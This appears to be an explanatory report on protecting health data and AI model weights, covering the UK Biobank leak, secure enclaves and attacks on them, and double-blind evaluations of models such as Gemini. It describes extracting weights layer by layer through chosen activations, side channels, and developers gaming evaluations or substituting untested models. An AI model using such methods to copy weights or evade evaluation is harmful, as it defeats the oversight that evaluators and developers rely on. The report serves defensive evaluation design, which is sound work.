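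UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers, advises researchers to suppress very small counts and round the others to a multiple of at least five. It also tells them to calculate totals from the rounded figures, or without the suppressed ones. Otherwise, a table might hide a count of 3 but show another count of 40 and a total of 43, and any reader could subtract to find the hidden count. For websites that let people explore summary statistics, UK Biobank wants at least 100 participants in each cell.

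Checkers also have to keep track of what they have already released, because two research teams could each publish one of the averages above without knowing about the other's work. Each release adds more combinations to consider, so checking tends to become slower or less thorough as a service grows.

### UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened to researchers in 2012. At first it sent approved researchers de-identified data to analyse on their own computers, under a contract that required them to keep it secure and delete it when the project ended. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received data this way. In a June report, UK Biobank (2026) counted about 1,500 institutions that had been allowed to download data and about 700 that had not confirmed deleting it.

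In 2021, UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to researchers generally, because its new whole-genome data ran to petabytes and was impractical to send out. In 2024, it required nearly all researchers to use the platform and made its own data files non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked whether a results file was really a copy of participants' records. In March 2026, the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that UK Biobank's promised safeguards "are undermined in practice".

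On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that its data was on sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace in China. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings to investigate. Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

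Ian Murray, the UK's technology minister, first described the incident as "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organization", according to TechRadar's *Health data from UK Biobank spotted for sale in China*. But according to the June report, the hospitals in two of the three cases said that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login. UK Biobank believes the people involved in all three cases altered the data and then exported it. It has had to rely heavily on the institutions' own accounts, and it still can't fully explain one of the listings.

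UK Biobank had adopted the Five Safes and had an answer to each question:

| Safe | UK Biobank's safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Approved only health research in the public interest | The data on sale came from approved projects |
| People | Vetted all researchers | Unregistered people borrowed logins |
| Data | Removed names, addresses and other identifiers | Someone who knew enough about a participant might still recognise the record |
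| Settings | Required secure storage by contract, then blocked downloads of its own files | Altered files passed as results |
| Outputs | Reviewed publications | Nobody checked the files that left the platform |

The last row shows that a safeguard can formally address the framework's question and still miss the most obvious way for data to leave. Reviewing publications protects against a careless table in a journal, but not against theft, because a thief doesn't need to publish anything.

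UK Biobank hadn't found the listings through its own monitoring either. The platform's operator checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that reviewing researchers before they get access isn't enough, and that institutions should remain accountable for what happens to the data afterwards.

### Accidents by honest researchers

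Approved users of UK Biobank had been exposing data by accident for some time. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some uploaded participants' data along with their code to GitHub, a code-sharing site. A Guardian investigation found one file with hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent about 80 legal requests to have such files taken down.

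The Guardian also tested whether removing names protected people. With one volunteer's consent, its journalists found a matching record using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. UK Biobank replies that it knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant without that person's cooperation. That is consistent with the Guardian's result, because someone who recognised a neighbour's record would have little reason to report it.

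The total number of exposures is uncertain. In a parliamentary debate reported in Westminster Brief's *UK Biobank Data*, a speaker quoted an Oxford academic who had called one case the "198th known exposure" since the previous summer. This is one academic's count, and it may include copies of the same file as separate exposures. UK Biobank says it now scans for misplaced data every day and has suspended a major US university over one researcher's carelessness.

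### The price of closing the gap

UK Biobank shut its research platform on 23 April 2026 and told users to expect it back in early May. More than 20,000 researchers lost access, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. The closure stopped analyses already running, and some researchers warned that they would miss thesis deadlines or funding milestones.

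The charity next planned to reopen in stages from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that at first they could work on the platform but not take any results away. Staff would then check outputs by hand, with limited capacity, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. An outside security company had approved the platform by 22 October, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and health-data authorities, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November. By then the platform had been closed for nearly seven months.

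UK Biobank had no output checks in April partly because it wanted to automate them. It estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It began working on a specification in March 2025 and was still choosing suppliers when the data went on sale. A small manual system might have protected participants in the meantime, though researchers would have had to wait longer for their results.

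By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. Those who first heard about the incident from the news were the most upset.

### A thousandth of the records, a thousandth of the weights

AI developers could borrow much of this, but a partial leak does less harm with weights than with health records. Leaking the records of a thousandth of UK Biobank's participants could harm each of those 500 people. If a thief took the same fraction of a one-terabyte weight file, that one gigabyte might reveal something about the model's design, but the thief would need nearly all the rest to run the model.

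Records are also small. A table with 100 facts about each of 500,000 people, at four bytes per fact, takes up:

500,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 200 megabytes

Under the one-gigabyte daily cap from the earlier example, someone could export the whole table in less than five hours, while the weights would take 1,000 days without compression. An egress limit therefore protects a large model well but health records poorly. UK Biobank's history fits this. It never made the whole-genome data downloadable, and the listings it traced involved ordinary tables.

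A thousand small leaks could add up to the complete weights file. But a developer that notices after the first ten has lost very little, whereas a hospital that notices after ten small leaks of patient records has already failed to protect some of its patients' privacy.

### Which of the five carry over

Safe people and safe settings are the easiest principles to apply to AI models. Developers that plan to let researchers connect remotely risk the kind of login sharing that happened at UK Biobank. The charity's new measures include compulsory two-factor authentication and a 15-minute inactivity limit, according to SC Media, but a researcher who lends a password can usually pass on the second code too. Sharing access is much harder in a supervised room.

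FSRDC-style vetting would have to start long before an evaluation, because a background check of two to three months would take longer than a 20-business-day evaluation. Developers or governments could clear a pool of evaluators in advance so they are ready when a new model arrives.

The requirement for safe projects is harder to apply to AI developers than to custodians of health data, who usually have little to fear from the findings. Similarly, when an economist at an FSRDC studies factories, the Census Bureau loses nothing if the factories look bad. But an AI developer that reviews a proposal to test its own model is deciding whether to allow research that could delay a product. Requiring projects to benefit the data's owner makes sense for the Census Bureau, but would be a poor rule for a company under evaluation.

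The "safe data" principle, which means removing sensitive detail before researchers see the data, hardly transfers to AI models. UK Biobank can replace a home address with a one-kilometre square, or a ten-kilometre square in sparsely populated areas, and most health research can still be done. A developer could remove dangerous knowledge from a model before showing it to outsiders, but then they couldn't test how dangerous the original was.

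OpenSAFELY's design has a fairly close equivalent for AI models. Researchers could debug a program on an open-weight model before submitting it, just as OpenSAFELY's users test their code on dummy data. A public log of every run would show whether the developer had blocked or delayed particular tests. But it might reveal the test questions, so the details would probably have to stay secret until the evaluation ended.

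### Knowledge that fits in a paragraph

Output checking is harder to apply to AI research than to statistics. Checkers at a statistical office have a clear target, information about an identifiable person or business. They can count how many people a figure describes, round the figure or withhold it. Checkers looking for dangerous knowledge in AI research have no equivalent minimum count to apply.

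An evaluator might get a model to explain how to make a toxin more stable. The explanation might be 300 words, or about two kilobytes, which no volume cap would stop. A checker trained in statistics probably wouldn't recognise the danger. A biologist might, but then both the biologist and the evaluator would know the method. How the evaluator got the answer could be just as sensitive, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others.

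A developer could release only scores, such as "63 of 100 questions correct", and have software mark the answers so that nobody reads them. This works for a fixed test with known answers, but it works badly when evaluators are looking for dangers nobody has thought of, because they have to read what the model wrote to recognise one.

Small trained models are also difficult to check before release. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data. A file of trained weights could therefore contain health records that a checker can't find by reading the numbers. The same problem arises when a researcher asks to take home a probe trained on a closed model's activations.

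The number of checkers might be less of a problem for AI developers. UK Biobank's estimate of 80 staff for more than 20,000 researchers is about one checker per 250 researchers, and a frontier model has far fewer outside evaluators. But judging each of the evaluators' outputs would take more expertise, and the developer would have to find checkers that both sides trusted.

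## Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while they are used

Blocking downloads and checking outputs restrict researchers but offer little protection against the people who run the servers, because an administrator with full control of a machine can usually read whatever is in its memory. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit over a network, but the processor still needs a readable copy.

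Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with numbers that stay encrypted, would avoid this problem. It is still too immature for AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.)

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is the practical alternative. The weights are still readable while the model runs, but only inside a part of the machine that the operator can't inspect. The SL5 draft uses the term "Weight Enclave" for an isolated network, though it requires similar hardware protection for the AI chips inside that network.

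### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a model in a cloud company's data centre without letting the cloud company read the weights. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, this takes roughly six steps:

1. The processor isolates and encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the operating system can't read it. It also turns off debugging tools, which an administrator could otherwise use to pause the program and look at its data.
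2. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software being loaded. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the code. Changing one character of the code gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. The hardware puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a built-in key. This signed report is called an attestation. It includes a public key from the enclave, which keeps the matching private key to itself.
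4. A key service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the programs the developer has approved.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only the enclave can decrypt it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The cloud company can still switch the server off or copy the encrypted file. A thief could keep the file for years, hoping that someone breaks the encryption or steals the key.

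The key service is now an obvious target. If it runs in the developer's ordinary cloud account, an intruder with an administrator's password could change its rules and get the key without attacking the enclave. The developer could instead run the service on its own machine, but would have to build and secure it. It could also put the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this last option.

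The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the enclave software. Otherwise, an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, let it collect the key and then exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

### Extending the protection to the AI chip

Large models run mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. An enclave on the main processor alone would therefore protect the weights only until it sent them to the accelerator.

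One solution is to build the protection into the accelerator. The weights arrive encrypted, the accelerator decrypts them in its own private memory, and it encrypts the results before sending them out. Like the main processor, it turns off debugging tools and can produce an attestation. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have a mode that works this way.

In the simplest version of this design, the key goes straight to the accelerator, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. In another version, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so both chips need protection. Nvidia's current systems work with a processor enclave.

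The other design, called a bridge, is for accelerators without these features. An enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. Hardware or the hypervisor (the software that divides a computer into virtual machines) prevents anything except the enclave from using the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the bridge "not airtight" because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted.

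In June 2025, Anthropic was working on a small program called a loader that would decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator, according to its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). Most of the software that runs Claude would stay outside the loader, so engineers could keep changing it without putting the weights at risk. The loader would run only programs that several engineers had reviewed and a secure server had signed.

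Anthropic said it would rely on its computing suppliers for physical and hypervisor security. It was also considering an egress limit at the loader and a rule that a request must pass a safety filter before the model can answer.

### How much speed it costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with the protection on and off on the same server, which had eight B200 (Blackwell) chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) made a similar comparison on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The table shows how much less text the models produced per second with the protection on, or how much slower training was.

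| Test | Chips | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, long answers, well-configured software | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| Same model, long answers | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Same model, short answers | 8 B200s | About 14% |
| Small model, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Mid-sized model, improved software | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 17.5% |

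Wang and colleagues report the last two results as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, protected speed. The table's percentages are relative to the normal speed.

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Most of the loss comes from encrypted communication, including the instructions that the main processor sends to the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 for each step of producing text:

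185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Without protection, the whole step took 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions and sending it all at once.

Hardware encryption may slow researchers' work more than ordinary customers' use. An interpretability experiment often has to stop partway through the model to read or change activations, so the software can't send all its instructions at once. When Asad and Grunseid had a small model run its instructions one at a time, the protection cut its speed from 246 tokens per second to 127. They didn't test interpretability experiments, but their result is a better guide to the likely slowdown than the 1.5% for a well-configured commercial service.

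Loading a model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it, so filling one B200's 183 gigabytes of memory would take about 52 seconds instead of less than four. The delay hardly matters for a model that then runs all day, but it would be more of a nuisance to an evaluator who had to switch between many versions.

Both sets of results have weaknesses. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if people think the protection barely slows a model. Wang and colleagues left Secure Boot off, which checks the software a computer starts with, so they may not have measured a fully secured system. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests on another Nvidia chip, the H200, in which the slowdown was greatest for short inputs and small batches. Overall, the slowdown no longer looks like a good reason to reject secure enclaves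 for ordinary use of a model, though it could still be a problem for some research.

### Who uses it for weights

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of hardware protection for weights in use. Nvidia has published a reference design for companies that want to run someone else's closed model on their own machines. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner encrypts the weights and decides which software may receive the key. A hospital could then run the model on its own patient records, in its own building, without ever having a readable copy of the weights.

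It is unclear how many developers protect the weights of their most capable models this way. In June 2025, Anthropic described its work as early and said it was too soon to predict what designs would result. It is uncertain whether Claude's weights have since moved to such a system. Cloud companies' sales of enclaves aren't evidence that frontier developers keep their weights in them, because customers also use enclaves to protect their own data.

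### Approved code can still leak the weights

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If a developer approved software with a hidden function for copying out the weights, the hardware would still measure it correctly, sign a valid report and receive the key, so someone has to read the code before approving it.

They also have to check that the program running in the enclave was built from the code they read. One method is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same code separately. If the results are identical, they know that nobody added anything during compilation.

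Developers disagree about how much code the parties need to see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the enclave's source code. Nvidia says that in practice the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's code and can agree on signed software, permitted network connections and rules for logs. But it accepts that high-security systems may need a source code review or an outside audit.

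Approving adjustable programs in advance would save researchers from waiting for a review of each experiment, but the attestation would cover only the general program, not the experiments they ran with it.

An enclave also doesn't stop distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. Nvidia lists several threats that its design doesn't cover, including flaws in the software that runs the model, dishonest key administrators and side channels. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as how long a calculation takes, that an attacker can use to work out secret data. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that used side channels to extract model weights.

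### Attacks by someone with the machine

Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, as do Intel and AMD, whose processors provide many of the enclaves. In September and October 2025, academics published three attacks that showed how much this exclusion matters. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of server memory, according to SecurityWeek. The third, TEE.fail, works on DDR4's successor, DDR5.

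| Attack | Researchers | What it undermined |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Secrets in Intel's SGX enclaves, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | The same, and attackers could also change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue, with an independent researcher | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and newer TDX, secrets in AMD's enclaves, and Nvidia's attestation |

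All three attacks require direct access to the server's hardware, and TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. These requirements rule out an ordinary remote hacker, but not a dishonest data-centre operator or the machine's owner.

The attacks are also cheap. The equipment used in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cost less than $1,000, and much of it is available second-hand. Earlier researchers had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000. WireTap also takes about $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. RAND's lowest class of attacker could afford this equipment, although that class has limited expertise and only a few days to spend on an attack.

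Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than reading the memory of one server. An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use it to sign reports about an enclave that doesn't exist. If a key service accepted any report with a valid signature and an approved fingerprint, it would send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key service, but wouldn't need physical access to the developer's data centre.

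Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs without any enclave, and found that they could present another computer's attestation as their own. They did this with two applications, a chatbot interface and a service for running code notebooks, but didn't try it on a frontier developer's systems, which may have further checks.

### The vendors' replies

Intel replied that its memory encryption was not designed to stop WireTap or Battering RAM, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It recommended a stronger mode on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the later attack of that name, confirmed that several recent generations of its server processors were affected but didn't change the company's position. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix,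 according to SC Media.

There may be no quick fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it couldn't change the memory encryption on current processors through an update. In 2026, they still expected this kind of attack to work for the foreseeable future.

Some users of enclaves have responded by checking where a machine is as well as what it is running. The key service can keep a list of individual processors in guarded buildings and refuse all others, even if their reports look valid. Intel advises users to find out how well a machine is physically protected, and says owners can identify the machines they control during attestation. These checks should stop an attacker from using a key from a second-hand server, but they wouldn't help if the attacker could get at a server on the list.

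Enclaves are therefore most useful where the building is already secure. In a developer's own guarded data centre, they can protect the weights from a hacker who takes over a server or an administrator who has a password but no physical access. They provide much weaker protection when encrypted weights are sent to a university, because anyone there with enough skill and time alone with the machine could try the attacks that the vendors don't claim to prevent.

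### What the accelerators still lack

Thiergart and colleagues finished the SL5 draft a few months after TEE.fail, and they see the same dependence on the main processor as a gap. They point out that Blackwell relies on an enclave in that processor to isolate its memory and verify its code. If the enclave fails, the accelerator's protection can fail with it.

One proposal is for the accelerator to control its own memory, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the server. The accelerator would block the main processor's access to that memory before decrypting anything, then encrypt the results before restoring access. The proposal also includes tamper protection around the accelerator's memory and the parts that do the calculations, where the weights have to be readable. A chip that detected tampering might erase its secrets.

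Even such an accelerator could give away the weights by running approved operations on the wrong inputs. Take a tiny layer with four weights, 3 and 5 in the first row and 2 and 7 in the second. Given the activations 1 and 0, it calculates:

3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3

2 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 2

If a layer has two columns of weights, multiplying them by the activations 1 and 0 gives the first column, and using 0 and 1 gives the second. Models normally multiply activations by weights, and a research tool might reasonably return activations. But an attacker who could choose the inputs and combine these two operations could copy a layer with 16,384 columns in 16,384 steps, subject to any egress limit.

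The SL5 draft suggests that chips check the order of operations. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that Thiergart and colleagues cite, the accelerator already does this and doesn't have to trust the main processor. The draft also suggests using larger operations tested in advance. Developers could do this without waiting for new chips, but it would make their software more complicated.

An interpretability researcher may have a good reason to put unusual activations into a layer and read the output, as the attacker in the example does. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either defence is practical for training, fine-tuning or interpretability. They also don't know whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time, because chip makers take years to develop new security features.

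## Evaluations in which neither side sees the other's secrets

The same kind of enclave that hides a developer's weights from a cloud company can hide an evaluator's test questions from the developer. Without an enclave, an evaluator who uses the developer's interface sends every question to the developer's servers, where staff could read or store it. If the model runs on the evaluator's machine instead, the questions stay private, but the evaluator could access the weights.

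Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. In their notation, *M* is the model's owner and *E* is the evaluator. *P* is the information each wants to hide, and *R* is what each needs from the other. The problem arises when both overlaps contain something:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

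An evaluator might need things that a developer wants to hide, such as activations, training data or a version of the model without safeguards. The developer, in turn, may want to be sure that the evaluator is keeping to agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch, which reveals the evaluator's questions even if the developer has no particular reason to read them.

### Why evaluators hide their questions

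A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen by accident if the questions are in a log that later becomes training data. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), earlier research found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models.

Some companies promise not to keep certain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from commercial interfaces.

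A dishonest developer could make its system behave differently during an evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected the American emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut back the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the system throughout.

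Secrecy can also limit what evaluators find. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that a developer could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence.

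A neutral intermediary who saw both sides' secrets could solve the problem without new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A double-blind evaluation uses an enclave as the intermediary.

### A joint evaluation step by step

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions and a developer has a secret model. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined. It goes roughly like this:

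1. The two sides agree on the test, and one of them rents an enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the enclave's attestation, to make sure that it is running the software they agreed on.
3. If their programs have to work closely together, each side provides a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or invented questions. The other side uses it to debug its own code.
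4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and any code for marking the answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they chose in advance, or to both. It then shuts down.

The review is awkward because the code can be secret too. A developer's code may reveal how its model is built, and an evaluator's code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send anything over a network.

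This setup should protect the questions well, because the developer's hidden code has no way to send them out and the answers go only to the evaluator. It protects the weights less well, because the evaluator receives the output of its own hidden code, which can copy out weights through a series of operations that are each harmless on their own. The developer therefore also needs to limit the size and type of the results.

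### A rehearsal with nothing secret

OpenMined first tried such an evaluation in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor enclave in Microsoft's cloud.

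The main result was that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Work done by people took up the other 96% or so. Some participants wanted a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser, instead of so much technical detail.

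The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture from the researcher, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for Claude. The pilot also couldn't show whether a company's security and legal staff would accept the arrangement for a model they wanted to protect.

### The Gemini evaluations

Google accepted this kind of evaluation in 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

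AVERI's test ran in Google's cloud on one H100 GPU and an Intel processor with a TDX enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff marked. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google did not see the prompts or answers in either evaluation, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

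The trial produced no public safety score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account. The trial is therefore evidence that the procedure works, but outsiders cannot judge from it whether Gemini is safe.

Google calls the model "frontier class", which is generous. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and had been generally available for over a year. It also fitted on a single H100. (Publishing this detail gives away a little about the model, since it suggests that the weights take up less than 80 gigabytes.)

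Trask and colleagues want to move to clusters of many chips next. The 2024 pilot's write-up warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information, so a larger version would need new protections.

The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, but they cite an Nvidia article for this figure and don't report their own measurement. Wang and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 17.5% on the same chips and cloud, though even that would matter little in a test of a few hundred prompts. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles.

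### How much AVERI had to trust Google

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report, which all three co-wrote, is more cautious and lists several places where AVERI had to take something on trust.

The most important is the code that runs Gemini. The plan was for any hidden parts to use only approved functions from open-source libraries, but Gemini also uses Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have been too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or rely on the approved list to restrict the hidden parts, and it accepted the arrangement knowing this.

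AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more here than for most enclave users. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. That is reassuring for a hospital renting a server from Google, because Google has little reason to want the hospital's records. But in this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. It also had physical control of the machines, which attacks like TEE.fail require.

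Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts. The arrangement probably protects well against the more likely problem of prompts ending up in an ordinary log and later in training data. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat.

Running the enclave in another company's cloud, as in the 2024 pilot, where Microsoft ran the machines, would be better for the evaluator. But Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre and bear the risk of a physical attack. Moving the enclave changes who bears this risk, so the best location may be a guarded building that neither side controls.

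### Reading activations inside an enclave

In the Gemini evaluations, the evaluators saw only the model's answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has worked with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, to design an arrangement for grey-box access. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written by Tinfoil staff, describes the results. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who leads the work at Pour Demain, also worked on the paper that defined AL1 to AL3.

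The design lets an auditor record activations, change them to steer the model, and see which of the model's specialised parts, called experts, handle each token. It also provides input gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Access controls and limits on outgoing data restrict what the auditor can take away.

The test ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The model is much larger than any that fits on one H100, but its weights were already public, so no developer had to decide whether to trust the system with a secret. The auditor used vllm-lens, a free program from UK AISI that copies a model's activations as it runs.

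To find out what slowed the model down, McCann-Sayles and Verma compared three set-ups with the hardware protection off and on:

| Set-up | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service, with instructions recorded and replayed | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Instructions sent one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Instructions sent one at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

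For GLM-5.1, the protection added 6.7% in normal service and 33.4% with vllm-lens. The times in the table therefore seem to come from another model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name.

This confirms what Asad and Grunseid's tests suggested about interpretability research. But the encryption isn't the largest cost. In the table, just turning off the recorded instructions makes the model about 3.5 times slower. With encryption and vllm-lens as well, it takes nearly five times as long as normal service without protection:

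2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9

McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could recover some of this by sending individual instructions only for the layers a researcher wants to see. They have a product to sell, but their table makes the method look slower than their headline figure of 33 to 38% does, which is some reason to believe the table. A fivefold slowdown would be a nuisance for a large study but hardly noticeable for a few hundred prompts.

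### Proofs instead of enclaves

Evaluators can use cryptography to check a model's answers without trusting a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why, an idea that researchers have also applied to inspecting nuclear warheads. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. The developer then returns each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof but can't work out the weights from it.

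A model's output can still leak information about its weights. If a model had a single weight and multiplied the input 4 by it to get 12, anyone who saw both numbers could work out that the weight was 3, even if the proof revealed nothing. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore don't prevent distillation or attacks like the one that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models.

The proofs are also expensive, because they have to cover the whole calculation. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token does roughly two trillion multiplications and additions per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that comes to:

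2 × 10¹² × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations

Producing a proof of a calculation takes far more computing than the calculation itself, whereas doing the calculation in an enclave adds only a fraction to the running time. Proofs are therefore much easier to use with small models than with the larger ones evaluators most want to test.

A more basic problem is that these proofs protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's, because the developer has to see each question to run the model and produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two 2024 proposals for zero-knowledge audits, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, assume that the developer sees the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues also knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a company isn't logging an evaluator's questions. For now, an enclave is the more practical way to protect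 both sides' secrets.

### Whether customers get the model that was tested

A perfectly private evaluation is of little use if the developer puts one model in the enclave and sells another. Bucknall and colleagues think developers have an incentive to do this, because the model that performs best in a safety test may not be the one customers like most.

An auditor can check that an enclave loaded the correct weights by comparing the fingerprint the enclave reports for them with a fingerprint of the public model. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that with an enclave, auditors "know they're testing the correct weights", but this is true only if the auditors have the public model's fingerprint. Trask and colleagues don't describe any such comparison for Gemini.

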